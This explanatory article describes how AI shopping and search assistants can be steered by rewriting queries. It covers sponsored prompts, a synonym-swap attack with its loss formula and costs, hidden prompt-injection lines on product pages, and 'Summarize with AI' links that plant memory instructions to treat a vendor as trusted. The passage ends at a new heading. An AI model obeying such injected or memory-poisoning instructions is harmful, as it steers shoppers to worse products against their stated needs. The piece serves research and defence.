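# Manipulating AI shopping and search agents by rewriting user queries

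## How a shopper's request becomes a ranked list

An AI shopping assistant is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, such as "a quiet vacuum cleaner under $200", and answers with a short list of products, usually in order and with reasons. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained to predict text, interprets the request, ranks the products and writes the recommendation. OpenAI offers an assistant inside ChatGPT, Amazon has Alexa for Shopping, and Google's AI Mode does a similar job inside a search engine. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle a transaction for them.

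These systems rank products against a query, the text they search with or compare products to. The query is seldom exactly what the shopper typed and may differ from it a good deal. Query rewriting is any change to the request before retrieval or ranking, regardless of who makes it or why. Most rewriting is routine and helpful, but a seller can also use it to promote a product, the target brand, without changing its price, quality or description.

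### From the request to the candidates

The shopper who wants a quiet vacuum cleaner may type the request or tap one that someone else wrote. The prompt is the full text sent to an LLM, including the user's request. A prompt provider is any service, website or person that suggests, edits or pre-fills that text. Amazon sells this role to advertisers through sponsored prompts, which are AI-written questions shown in shopping results and on product pages. Tapping one opens a conversation with Alexa for Shopping, which absorbed Amazon's earlier assistant Rufus in May 2026. A shopper who would have asked about quiet vacuums in general can instead start with a question about one particular vacuum.

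The assistant may then ask follow-up questions. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) gives a sample request close to this one, for the quietest cordless stick vacuum for a small apartment. ChatGPT follows such a request with questions about budget, who the item is for and which features matter, and it can also use what it has stored from earlier conversations. A screenshot in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Fan-Out Prompts To Narrow Your Query* (2026) shows Google's AI Mode asking a shopper what type of games they will mainly play, with four answers to choose from. For a vacuum, the assistant might ask, "Do you have pets?" If the shopper says yes, hair removal, and therefore suction, is added to a request that had covered only noise and price.

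Next the system turns the conversation into something a search engine can use. *MACS* (2026), a research design for a shopping agent, converts the message into labelled fields, such as a budget or a list of excluded brands, and works out what "show me something cheaper" refers to. It also inserts hints before any LLM sees the message. For example, "for my son" becomes a note that the product is for school. This guess is often right, but the son may be a toddler or an adult. Ordinary code can do this work as well as a model can. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM-based agent as a model plus a "harness", the code around the model that builds its prompts and calls its tools.

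ChatGPT's web search also rewrites the user's question, typically into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. If a user has told ChatGPT that they are vegan and live in San Francisco, it may rewrite a question about nearby restaurants as "good vegan restaurants San Francisco".

In fan-out, an AI search tool splits one request into several queries of its own. Google gives the example of a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. The first query favors weedkillers and the second favors alternatives, so the mix of queries affects which products turn up. Search Engine Journal quotes Google's Robby Stein on Deep Search, a mode for harder questions that can issue dozens or even hundreds of background queries.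 Stein used it to research home safes, and it brought in considerations a shopper might not have known to ask about, such as fire ratings and insurance.

The system sends the queries to a catalogue or a web index, which returns candidates. The system then places their text in the LLM's prompt, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation. A vacuum cleaner that no query returns cannot appear in the ranked list, no matter how quiet it is.

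Retrieval can also run in rounds, with the pages found in one round shaping the queries in the next. OpenAI gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks about cancer drugs that act on a target called CCR8. ChatGPT might begin with a general query and, after reviewing the results, search for "CHS-114 conference 2025", even though the researcher never typed "CHS-114".

### How a language model puts products in order

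An LLM ranker is an LLM that reads a query and a set of candidate products or pages, then puts the candidates in order. It can do this in several ways. To rank ten vacuum cleaners, a pointwise ranker rates each one in a separate call and sorts the ratings. A pairwise ranker compares them two at a time, which takes 45 comparisons to cover every pair. A listwise ranker receives the query and all ten descriptions in a single prompt and writes out the whole order. It writes the list piece by piece rather than calculating it with a formula, so anything in the prompt can influence which product it names first, including the query, the product's own description, the competing descriptions, and the sequence in which the descriptions appear.

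*E-GEO* (2025) is a test bed for sellers' attempts to make AI systems favour their listings (the product text a seller controls). It uses the listwise method, giving an LLM ten listings and asking for one complete ranking, and repeats this with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Like much of the laboratory work in this field, it assumes that a bare model with a ranking prompt has to stand in for a deployed assistant, because outsiders cannot inspect one. This is reasonable for studying how models respond to wording, but it leaves out any filters, business rules and stored preferences a company has added.

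In a conversational answer, the ranking may simply be the order in which products are mentioned. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, turn that order into scores. With eight products, the first one mentioned gets 8 points, the next gets 7, and any product left out gets 0. They shuffled the products and repeated each request ten times, because a single answer is weak evidence. To find out what determined the order, they also swapped web pages between products, so that one brand's name appeared with another brand's text. The models differed significantly in how much the ranking depended on the product's name, the content of its page and its position in the prompt. A model can therefore favour a brand for reasons that don't appear in the retrieved pages. OpenAI acknowledges something similar in *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, where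 it explains that product results depend partly on responses the model generates before it considers any new search results.

The model then adds further interpretation when it writes the answer. ChatGPT may simplify product titles and attach labels such as "Budget-friendly", which might mean only that reviewers often mention good value. The price it first shows comes from the first merchant listed and may not be the lowest.

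Sometimes the assistant also makes the purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced in November a way for agents to pay with the user's approval, initially for Pro subscribers in the United States. Amazon Ads says its Alexa+ Agentic Ads let a customer go from seeing an advertisement to completing the purchase in one conversation. Requiring approval protects the shopper against an unwanted charge but only weakly against a changed query, because the shopper approves a product and a price and may never learn what the system searched for.

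### Why a changed query is enough

Suppose two vacuum cleaners under $200 remain. Product A scores 9 out of 10 for quietness and 5 for suction. Product B scores 4 for quietness and 9 for suction. The shopper asked for a quiet one, so the ranker gives quietness a weight of 0.8 and suction 0.2. If somebody rewrites the request as "a powerful vacuum cleaner under $200", the weights swap.

| Query | Product A | Product B | Winner |
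|---|---|---|---|
| "quiet" (0.8 quietness, 0.2 suction) | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.0 | A |
| "powerful" (0.2 quietness, 0.8 suction) | 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8 | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.0 | B |

No listing changed. Neither did the products, and the ranker did its job correctly both times.

A's lead over B is 9*w* − 4, where *w* is the weight on quietness, so a rewrite has to push *w* below about 0.44 to put B first. A rewrite that weights the two concerns equally still leaves A ahead, 7.0 to 6.5. Products with closer scores can be reordered by a smaller change in weight.

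Regret measures the harm to the shopper as how much worse the chosen product is for them than the best one available. It must be calculated with the shopper's own weights. Under those weights, A scores 8.2 and B scores 5.0, so choosing B gives a regret of 3.2 points, even though the system reports B as an excellent match.

The numbers are only an illustration, since an LLM ranker does not hold explicit weights, but the behaviour they represent is common. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT will focus more on price if they specify a budget of $30, and may focus on other aspects if they do not mention price. A rewrite can also exclude a product before ranking begins. If a catalogue search for "powerful vacuum cleaner" does not return A, the ranker never receives it.

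The change is therefore hard to catch by looking at sellers. The ranking prompt in *E-GEO* includes an instruction to name products whose descriptions look misleading or manipulative. This is a sensible check on listings, but it would find nothing here because both descriptions are honest.

### Who can alter the request

Six parties have an opening between the shopper's first thought and the final list.

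| Party | When it acts | What it could do to the vacuum request | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt provider | Before the shopper sends anything | Suggest "powerful" in place of "quiet" | A fee or commission from the target brand |
| Website | When the shopper follows a link or taps an ad | Open the assistant with a question about one model | Advertising income, or sales of its own goods |
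| Assistant | During the conversation | Ask about pet hair and never about noise | Commission, advertising, a quicker sale |
| Platform (the store or search company) | Between the conversation and the index | Shorten the request to "vacuum cleaner" | More purchases and more advertising revenue |
| AI model | When it writes its own search queries | Add a brand name common in its training text | Nothing itself; the brand benefits |
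| Retrieved page | After the first search | Supply a product name for the next query, or a planted instruction | A sale or a visit for the page's owner |

Several parties can be involved in a single shopping question. In June 2026, Amazon Ads' *The new creative advantage* announced that sponsored prompts, which are ads containing a ready-written question, would also appear on other companies' websites from July. Someone reading a news site might tap an ad with the question "What hair types is this best for?" and land in a conversation with Alexa for Shopping. The brand pays for the ad, Amazon's software writes the question from the brand's own material, the publisher provides the space, and the assistant answers. According to EMARKETER's *Rufus ads open a window into Amazon's AI*, advertisers get the text of the prompts and some performance figures, but not full transcripts of the conversations.

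Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) reports that almost one in five shoppers who use a prompt go on to ask more about the brand, and that adding prompts to a Sponsored Brands ad increases conversions (roughly, purchases) by 6%. Amazon also says that seven in ten customers who buy after clicking a Sponsored Brands prompt are new to the brand. Amazon sells these ads, and its figures do not measure whether shoppers ended up with a worse product.

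Unlike the other points of manipulation, the retrieved page takes effect after the shopper's request has gone through. The crudest way to exploit it is prompt injection, which means placing text where an LLM will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a vacuum cleaner's web page could carry a hidden line stating that the user cares most about suction. Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the weakness to the blurred distinction between instructions and data, which both reach the model as text in the same prompt. Most injection of this kind belongs with attacks on listings, but a line about what the user wants alters the request itself. A milder option for page owners is to guess the fan-out queries and publish a page for each one. This violates Google's spam policy when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers.

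### Telling help from manipulation

Rewriting requests is still useful. Shoppers write "NB down jacket" and mean New Balance, and a store that searches for the letters "NB" serves them badly. *Relevance Matters* (2026), a study of query rewriting for online stores, gives the expansion of "NB" to "New Balance" as a successful case. Longer requests, such as "quiet vacuum cleaner under $200, not too heavy, for a flat with thin walls", need even more help. Store search engines have been tuned for short, common queries, and a long request can return nothing. *LEAPS* (2026), a system built for the Chinese shopping site Taobao, addresses requests that combine several requirements, a description of the situation and things the shopper does not want. It breaks each request into complementary queries so that some products come back.

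Manipulation uses the same machinery, so the fact that a system rewrote the request settles nothing. Three tests help.

A rewritten query can lose needs the shopper stated. *Relevance Matters* shows "Xiaomi pad" turning into "tablet", which drops the brand, and the study's model marks that rewrite as not relevant. This can happen without anyone intending harm. *MACS* loosens lower-priority requirements when it has to, which is useful if nothing matches, but someone has to decide which requirements are lower priority. Offering a vacuum at $210 is different from dropping the noise requirement without telling the shopper. Additions deserve more tolerance than deletions. Adding "cordless" may be a fair guess about what someone in a flat wants, as long as it doesn't displace something the shopper asked for.

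Shoppers can see a clarifying question and can read a suggested prompt before tapping it, but they usually can't see a query run in the background. Hiding a change is little evidence of manipulation on its own, since nobody wants to approve every spelling correction. Visibility matters because it gives shoppers a chance to object, but even those who read a prompt closely may not notice what a different wording would have brought up.

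Another test is whether the change follows a payment or a seller's interest. The rewriting model in *Relevance Matters* is trained with a reward based partly on relevance and partly on whether the results lead to purchases. These goals often agree, but when they conflict, the reward can favour the query that sells more, even though no brand has paid. A sponsored prompt is paid for, but it may do the shopper no harm if it is plainly labelled and leads to a quiet vacuum that costs $180. Secretly replacing "quiet" with "powerful" because B's maker pays is the clearest case of manipulation, since it fails all three tests.

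Payment is usually the hardest part for outsiders to establish. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's product results are not ads. In October 2026 it also said the results were chosen independently and not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships", but both of those assurances were gone from the page by 5 December. Their removal does not show that partnerships now affect the ranking, but it leaves outsiders with fewer assurances to check. Without access to anyone's contracts, researchers can still hold the products and their listings fixed, change only the wording of the request, and record which brand moves up.

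## Suggested prompts with swapped synonyms

In *LLM Whisperer*, Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2025) swapped a few words of a shopping request for near-synonyms, without changing the chatbot, and counted how often the answers named a brand they had picked in advance. Some swaps had no effect, but others multiplied the brand's mentions. People who read the altered requests rarely found anything odd about them.

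### What the attacker can do

The attacker is a prompt provider. Good prompts take effort to write, so people borrow them, and Lin and colleagues describe three sources. A shop's chatbot may suggest prompts, as Amazon's Rufus did. A separate service or browser extension may rewrite what the user typed, supposedly to improve it. Or someone may post ready-made prompts in a public library for people to copy. A link that opens a chatbot with the prompt already filled in would also work.

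This attacker can't retrain the LLM, or finds it too expensive, and can't add hidden instructions to it, but can test prompts on it before releasing them. The attack succeeds if the model recommends the target brand more often than it would with the original prompt, and if neither the prompt nor the answer makes the user suspicious. The brand doesn't have to come first, and rivals may gain mentions too, so the goal is closer to advertising than to rigging a ranking.

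### Picking the words

Ordinary thesauruses were too loose. WordNet, a large database of English word meanings, lists "raw" as a synonym for "newest", but shoppers wouldn't use "raw" to ask for the newest smartphone. Lin and colleagues therefore compiled their own dictionary for shopping requests, with 94 words in 36 groups.

Even a small dictionary of synonyms produces many versions of a prompt, because the choices multiply. Five replaceable words with four options each give 1,024 versions, and one prompt in the study had 6,144. Collecting 1,000 answers to every version of that prompt would take more than six million runs, so the attacker needs a faster method.

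The shortcut uses the way an LLM writes. Before each new token (a word or piece of a word), the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The attacker gives each candidate prompt a score, called a loss:

loss = −log p(next words in *T* | prompt)

Here *T* is the set of words that evoke the target brand, and the vertical bar means "given". For Apple laptops, *T* might contain "MacBook" and "Apple". Suppose that after the original prompt, the model's next word has a 3% chance of being "MacBook" and a 5% chance of being "Apple". The combined probability is 0.08 and the loss, using natural logarithms, is 2.53. If swapping one adjective raises the combined probability to 0.20, the loss falls to 1.61. The attacker computes the loss for every candidate prompt and keeps the one with the lowest.

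The formula is a proxy for what the attacker wants, because it covers only the words immediately after the prompt and a chatbot may take a sentence or two to name a brand. Lin and colleagues therefore checked each winning prompt by generating real answers and counting how many named the brand within the first 64 tokens. The method doesn't require the model's weights, but it does require token probabilities, which they could get from open models but not from closed ones such as Claude and GPT. An attacker without those probabilities would have to collect answers to a smaller number of candidate prompts and compare how often they named the brand.

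### The console example

One base prompt, with Xbox as the target brand, starts "Can you recommend the ultimate video game console". The rest of the prompt specifies that the console should have top-notch graphics, diverse gaming options and extras such as online connectivity, and be suitable for casual and hardcore gamers. The altered version changes "ultimate" to "superior", "diverse" to "dissimilar" and "suitable" to "appropriate".

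The model was the version of Llama 3 tuned to follow instructions. The share of its answers that named Xbox in the first 64 tokens rose 32.9 percentage points, from 18.9% with the original prompt to 51.8% with the altered one. In longer answers, the gain was 55.9 points.

"Dissimilar gaming options" is poor English, and a careful reader might notice it. But the prompt is still a request for the same things and doesn't hint at any brand, so its wording provides no added reason to recommend Xbox. Lin and colleagues suspect that some words appear near certain brands in the training text. When asked for a "reliable" streaming service, for example, the models almost always recommend Netflix, which online articles often call reliable. The researchers couldn't find such a link for every prompt that worked, and replacing more words didn't consistently increase the gain.

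### The average gain and the largest one

The full experiment covered 77 product categories and 449 base prompts. Each base prompt had one altered version for every brand listed in its category, which made 1,809 altered prompts per model. Six open models with up to 8 billion parameters answered them: two versions of Llama 3, one each of Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral, and a very small Qwen. Every prompt received 1,000 responses. A second set of tests applied the method to societal questions, such as which US president was the most influential.

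Altered prompts increased brand mentions by 0.43 to 2.05 percentage points on average, depending on the model, or about 4 to 21 extra mentions per thousand answers. These averages exclude brands that the original prompt almost never produced and those it already produced more than half the time. The largest gain in the study was 78.3 points.

A prompt provider can test hundreds of prompts and suggest only the most effective one to everybody, so the attack can be much stronger than its small average effect suggests. Large effects also take few answers to detect. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, about 30 answers per wording are enough to detect a jump like the one from 18.9% to 51.8%. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 answers per wording, but the attacker has little reason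 to look for such a small effect.

The 78.3 points are still more than most attackers could expect, because they are the best result across all categories, brands, prompts and models. A provider working for one vacuum cleaner brand can use only vacuum cleaner prompts, and only on the model its users have. The study had about six base prompts per category, but the provider could write more. The published examples also suggest that sizeable gains aren't limited to one unusual case: 52.8 points for Samsung televisions on Gemma, 38.4 for Levi's jeans on Mistral and 27.6 for Canon cameras on Llama 2.

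The search costs little. Lin and colleagues put the price of showing one social media advertisement at 0.4 to 1 cent, and argue that a handful of extra mentions would pay for a synonym attack. This understates the attacker's cost, because it covers scoring only one prompt and the attacker has to score all the candidates. At their prices, scoring 6,144 candidates would cost about 37 cents on the cheapest model and $74 on the most expensive. At 0.4 cents a mention, the attacker would need roughly 90 extra mentions to break even on the cheapest model and 18,500 on the most expensive. Once the search is done, the prompt costs the attacker nothing more, because the users run it themselves.

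### Paraphrases move brands further

Before they built the synonym method, Lin and colleagues compared the base prompts within each category, which ask for the same type of product in different words. The rate at which a model named a brand differed by up to 100 percentage points between these prompts. Gemma never named Instant Pot in the opening of its answers to one request for a pressure cooker, but always did for another. For Dyson, the rates for two vacuum cleaner requests were 0.1% and 100%.

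These pairs differ in more than wording, because ChatGPT wrote them when told to rephrase a question and "add details". One of the two pressure cooker prompts mentions cooking presets and a digital display, and the other mentions durable construction. In another pair, Mistral never named Google when the prompt asked for an email provider with end-to-end encryption, but did so 95.5% of the time when the prompt stressed accessibility and customisation. A person giving advice might well answer those two prompts differently. The 100-point result therefore reflects both fragile model behaviour and sensible responses to a changed request, so the synonym experiment is clearer evidence that wording alone matters.

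The distinction hardly matters to an attacker. Paraphrasing needs no token probabilities, so it works on any chatbot, and it lets a provider slip in a requirement that favours its client. But it takes more work, because the attacker has to generate many answers to every version, and a reader is more likely to notice that the request has changed.

### What people noticed and which brand they picked

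Lin and colleagues then recruited 845 people in the United States and asked them to imagine shopping with a chatbot that suggests prompts. The researchers used six pairs of prompts, each for a different kind of product or service. Each participant saw one prompt, either original or altered, followed by one answer. The researchers chose pairs with the largest gains, from categories that people said they cared about and might use a chatbot for, so the results show what a well-chosen attack could do to readers but provide little evidence about an average one.

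Participants rated the prompt and the answer on eight measures, including clarity, bias and satisfaction, which gave 48 comparisons across the six pairs. In 42 of these, the ratings were statistically equivalent, meaning that any difference fell within a fixed margin of 0.5. Three of the six exceptions favoured the attacker: participants liked the altered laptop prompt better, were more satisfied with the altered parcel delivery answers, and were more willing to follow them. Two comparisons were inconclusive, and in the last, participants found the altered games console prompt less clear. Nobody saw the two versions side by side, so the ratings show that the altered prompts looked normal on their own, as a user would see them.

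After reading the answer, participants also said which brand they would pick, which brands it had recommended, and which one it had put on top.

| Category | Picked the target brand | Noticed it as recommended | Saw it as the top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Televisions | 25.0% → 57.1% | 33.8% → 80.0% | 35.3% → 82.9% |
| Parcel delivery | 10.6% → 41.4% | 22.7% → 58.6% | 13.6% → 44.3% |
| Investment platforms | 14.1% → 40.3% | 38.0% → 58.4% | 14.1% → 42.9% |
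| Games consoles | 0.0% → 11.2% | 18.3% → 64.8% | 0.0% → 1.4% (n.s.) |
| Internet providers | 23.9% → 39.1% (n.s.) | 46.2% → 78.2% | 34.3% → 50.7% (n.s.) |
| Laptops | 5.3% → 7.1% (n.s.) | 61.3% → 74.3% (n.s.) | 1.3% → 0.0% (n.s.) |

*Original prompt → altered prompt; n.s. = not statistically significant.*

For laptops, no measure changed significantly. For internet providers, more people noticed the brand, but the increase in people picking it was not significant. With about 70 people per group, a real difference of 15 points can easily fail to reach significance, so the internet provider result is best treated as inconclusive. The attack seems more likely to have failed for laptops, where most participants had already noticed the brand with the original prompt and hardly anyone wanted it with either prompt.

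Participants made hypothetical choices, without spending money or seeing prices, photographs or reviews. A shopper buying a television would probably check more than one paragraph of text, so the swing from 25.0% to 57.1% is likely to overstate the effect on sales. For every ten extra words before the brand's first mention in the answer, participants were 5.9% less likely to call it the top recommendation, which supports using a loss that rewards early mentions.

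### From small models to closed ones

None of the six models resembles what a shopper would use at the end of 2026. Lin and colleagues also tested one commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the prompt pairs that had worked best on four of the open models.

Some of the gains remained. Changing "the ultimate gas station" to "the premier gas station" raised Shell's share of mentions from 10.3% to 57.4% on Gemma and from 41.7% to 90.1% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Changing "superior" to "premier" in a question about investment platforms raised Fidelity's share from 21.9% to 56.7% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

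How well the gains transferred depended on the pair of models. Gains on instruction-tuned Llama 3 had a correlation of 0.86 with those on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 1 would be a perfect match. For most other pairs, the correlation was below 0.4. An attacker who practises on an open model therefore needs one that behaves like the target, and can identify it only by testing on the target too.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, and the later studies don't repeat the attack on its successors. They do measure how much a current assistant's recommendations vary when the prompt stays the same, and how much more they vary when someone changes it, which bears on whether the attack would still work.

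### The same question, asked twice

Current assistants often recommend different brands even when the prompt is identical. Rand Fishkin of the software company SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai had 600 volunteers run 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times, according to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews each returned the same brand list less than 1% of the time, and the same list in the same order less than 0.1% of the time. How often a brand appeared varied less than its position in the list.

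An exact match is a strict standard, since one extra brand at the bottom of a list breaks it. Most researchers use the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of five brands with three in common contain seven distinct brands, so their overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43.

In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked the public versions of three services 117 real product questions, three times each. The average overlap in products between repeats was 0.178 for ChatGPT, 0.287 for Gemini and 0.421 for AI Overviews. These figures are somewhat too low because "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" were counted as different products. ChatGPT nevertheless presented its choices confidently, stating a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended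 a product.

Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer ran the largest set of repeats in *Ask Again* (2026). They tested 200 prompts, 40 of them about products, on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, running each prompt 50 times per service in each country. After merging different names for the same item, they found an average overlap of 0.60. Two answers to the same prompt still put a different item first 32% of the time. Differences in sources explained little of this variation. Even when two ChatGPT answers used the same search query and cited the same sites, their lists could differ.

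This noise hides a prompt provider's manipulation, because a shopper whose friend gets a different brand has no reason to suspect the prompt. But it also makes the provider's own tests less certain when two brands are close. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that eight runs were nearly always enough to identify the most frequent first item when it led the runner-up by at least 40 points. When the gap was 10 points or less, eight runs were enough only about half the time, and 25 runs were enough about 60% of the time.

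Random variation in answers does not cancel the attack, because the attack works by making a brand more likely to appear. If a wording raises the share of answers that recommend a brand from 20% to 50%, any one answer may still omit it, but 10,000 users will see about 3,000 more recommendations for it in total.

### Does wording still matter on current models?

To show that wording matters, a test has to find larger differences between wordings than between repeated runs of the same prompt. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt. It tested GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search on. The light rewordings included synonym swaps, such as "best CRM" to "top CRM" (customer relationship management software), and changes of form, such as turning a question into a command. The brands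 recommended for two wordings of the same request had an average overlap of 0.288, compared with 0.50 to 0.61 for identical prompts. For lists of equal length, this means that two wordings shared about 45% of their brands, while two runs of one wording shared 67% to 76%.

When the rewording added a real constraint, such as a country or a company size, the overlap fell to 0.135. This drop is less worrying because a different request should get a different answer. Giving the models more time to reason made little difference in either case.

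The gap between repeated prompts and lightly reworded ones is large, but some of it may come from the prompts themselves, because Jack and colleagues measured the repeats on 50 prompts and the rewordings on about 20 others. This is plausible because Busch-Geertsema and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the variation in stability to the individual prompt. Jack and colleagues also work for Unusual, an AI visibility company, and their paper argues against the prompt-tracking tools that other firms sell.

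By contrast, the earlier *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) reports that brand lists from ChatGPT and Gemini stayed mostly stable when prompts were paraphrased, with overlaps of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 for Gemini in most product areas. Perplexity's lists changed more in some areas. Rewording changed which articles an assistant cited more than which brands it named. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different models, and nobody has run both designs on the same systems, so the size of the effect on current assistants remains uncertain.

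Both studies measure change in any direction, but a prompt provider needs change towards one brand. The most useful evidence on this comes from *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026). Parikh asked 102 current models about 42 kinds of brand, varying little besides the verb. The models mostly answered Nike when told to "name" a running shoe brand and Brooks when asked to "recommend" one. Switching from "name" to "recommend" changed the most common answer across all the models in 16 of the 42 categories, while switching from "name" to "choose" changed it in 6. When models first gave recommendations and then had to say which they would pick, the most common pick differed from the "name" answer in 26 categories.

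Unlike the noise, these shifts are consistent across companies. When Parikh split the "name" answers in half, both halves agreed on the leading brand in every category. The shift appears to come from training. In three open models whose developers published each training stage, the preference for the recommended brand grew by 11 to 24 points during the stage that teaches a model which of two answers is better, even though its training examples contained almost no brands.

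A provider working for Nike could therefore suggest a prompt in which shoppers ask the chatbot to name a brand, and one working for Brooks could suggest a prompt in which they ask it to recommend one. Few shoppers would see a trick in either prompt. But the provider can't control which brands a synonym favours. The verb "recommend" tends to favour specialist brands, so it doesn't help other clients.

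Parikh also provides the best evidence against a simple synonym attack on newer models. In 14 of the models, two rewordings of the "recommend" question left the leading brand unchanged in 34 to 36 of 39 categories. The swaps in the console example are similarly mild, since the prompt still asks for a recommendation. The attack could still work, because a brand can gain 20 points without taking the lead, and Lin and colleagues never required it to lead. But Parikh's results suggest that an attacker will succeed more often by changing what the prompt asks the model to do than by swapping adjectives.

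The questions were short, most asked for a single name, and the models answered from memory. A deployed assistant that searches the web may behave differently, and so may the same company's model when accessed through its API. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT's public site and OpenAI's API within a second of each other. On average, the two answers shared only 12.0% of the source sites they displayed, so an attacker who tunes a prompt on one can't assume it will work on the other.

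Wording still affects which brands 2026 models mention, and one kind of wording change shifts the results in a predictable direction. Only tests on small open models and GPT-3.5 Turbo show that an attacker can choose a brand first and then find harmless synonyms that promote it.

### Warnings and audits

Lin and colleagues compare a borrowed prompt to code copied from a stranger's website, and propose that chatbots and prompt libraries warn users about prompts from untrusted sources. They also suggest education campaigns, along with standard labels, modelled on nutrition labels, that would explain a chatbot's weaknesses before people use it. They concede that warnings and labels can only be part of the solution.

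The researchers didn't test any warnings, but a warning would probably do little. Altered prompts look like unaltered ones, so the warning would have to appear on both, and people learn to ignore messages that are almost always irrelevant. A chatbot can display warnings about prompts from elsewhere, but if its owner writes the biased suggestions, the owner would have to warn users about its own suggestions.

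They also suggest that developers make models less sensitive to small changes in wording, which regulators might have to require. Auditors could regularly test prompt providers for bias towards particular brands and tell users what they find.

Such an audit would need far more runs than many studies use. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) estimates that a test with five runs per prompt has only a 15% to 19% chance of detecting even a large difference in how many brands the answers name. Raising that chance to 80% takes 15 to 25 runs per prompt. Differences between wordings are especially hard to detect. Five runs were enough to distinguish 250 different questions, with a reliability of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, but for five versions of one Valentine's gift question the reliability was 0.27, with an uncertainty range that extended to zero. Żatuchin, who is affiliated with a company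 that sells these audits, withdrew an earlier set of fixed run counts based on synthetic data. He now advises auditors to run a small pilot first, then set the number of runs per prompt at four times the variance between repeats divided by the variance between prompts. If the variance between repeats is five times the variance between prompts, each prompt needs 20 runs.

An auditor also needs a baseline to compare the suspect prompt with. When a service rewrites a shopper's query, the obvious baseline is the original query. A prompt from a library has no original, and "ultimate" is no more neutral than "superior". The auditor can show that the model names Xbox far more often with one wording than with another, but can't call either wording biased until someone decides how often the model would name Xbox if the prompt were fair.

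## "Summarize with AI" links that write the user's prompt

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were adding buttons to their websites with labels such as "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a prompt the company had already filled in. The prompt included promotional instructions, such as to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning. Lin and colleagues had measured in a laboratory how much changing a prompt can promote a brand. Microsoft found businesses trying something similar on the public, but didn't measure what they gained from it.

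### From a button to a saved memory

Suppose a retailer publishes a guide to vacuum cleaners with a "Summarize with AI" button under the headline. The button is an ordinary link to an assistant such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude, with the text of a prompt at the end of its address. The assistant's website copies that text into the box where the user normally types. Most major assistants accept these links, which can also be used legitimately, such as when a recipe site offers a button that fills in a question about substitutes for eggs.

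The retailer's prompt begins with a request to summarise the guide, as the button's label indicates. It then adds a request to remember the retailer as a trusted source on home appliances. Some assistants send the prompt automatically, and others only after the reader presses Enter. Either way, the model receives both requests as the user's own message.

Any lasting effect of the second request depends on the assistant's memory, which keeps facts and instructions between conversations. Memory normally holds things like a preferred writing style or project details. If the model complies, it saves a note about the retailer alongside them and also gives the reader the summary they wanted.

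Three months later, the same person asks for a quiet vacuum cleaner under $200. The assistant can also draw on its saved memories, so the prompt may include a preference the shopper never expressed, even though nobody changed what they typed. The assistant might give the retailer's guide extra weight or add the retailer's name to a web search, much as ChatGPT can add a remembered diet to a restaurant search. A saved memory can affect later questions until someone deletes it, whereas a synonym swap has to reach the shopper again for each new question.

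### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts that tried to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, software and recipes. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives the number of companies as over 50, but that figure comes from an AI-generated summary and seems to be a count of prompts.

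All 31 were real businesses, not hackers or scammers, and one sold security products. Most of the published examples are instructions for the assistant to treat the company as an authority on its subject. The most aggressive prompts put marketing copy, including product features and selling points, into the assistant's memory.

The count doesn't measure how common the practice is. It could have missed web page buttons whose links nobody emailed, so the true number of companies is probably higher. Microsoft also doesn't say how many AI links it reviewed, so the 50 prompts can't be expressed as a share of the total.

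After Microsoft's report, Reflectiz, which sells website monitoring, published *AI Recommendation Poisoning*. It describes such buttons on live commercial sites but reports that most pre-filled AI links are benign. In a case close to shopping, a security vendor had put "ask AI" buttons on the pages where it compared itself with competitors. The Grok button's prompt restricted the summary to the vendor's own page, then instructed the assistant to save the vendor's domain as a trusted source. A buyer who clicked for a second opinion would therefore get only the vendor's view, and might get it again in later conversations.

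### A free marketing tactic

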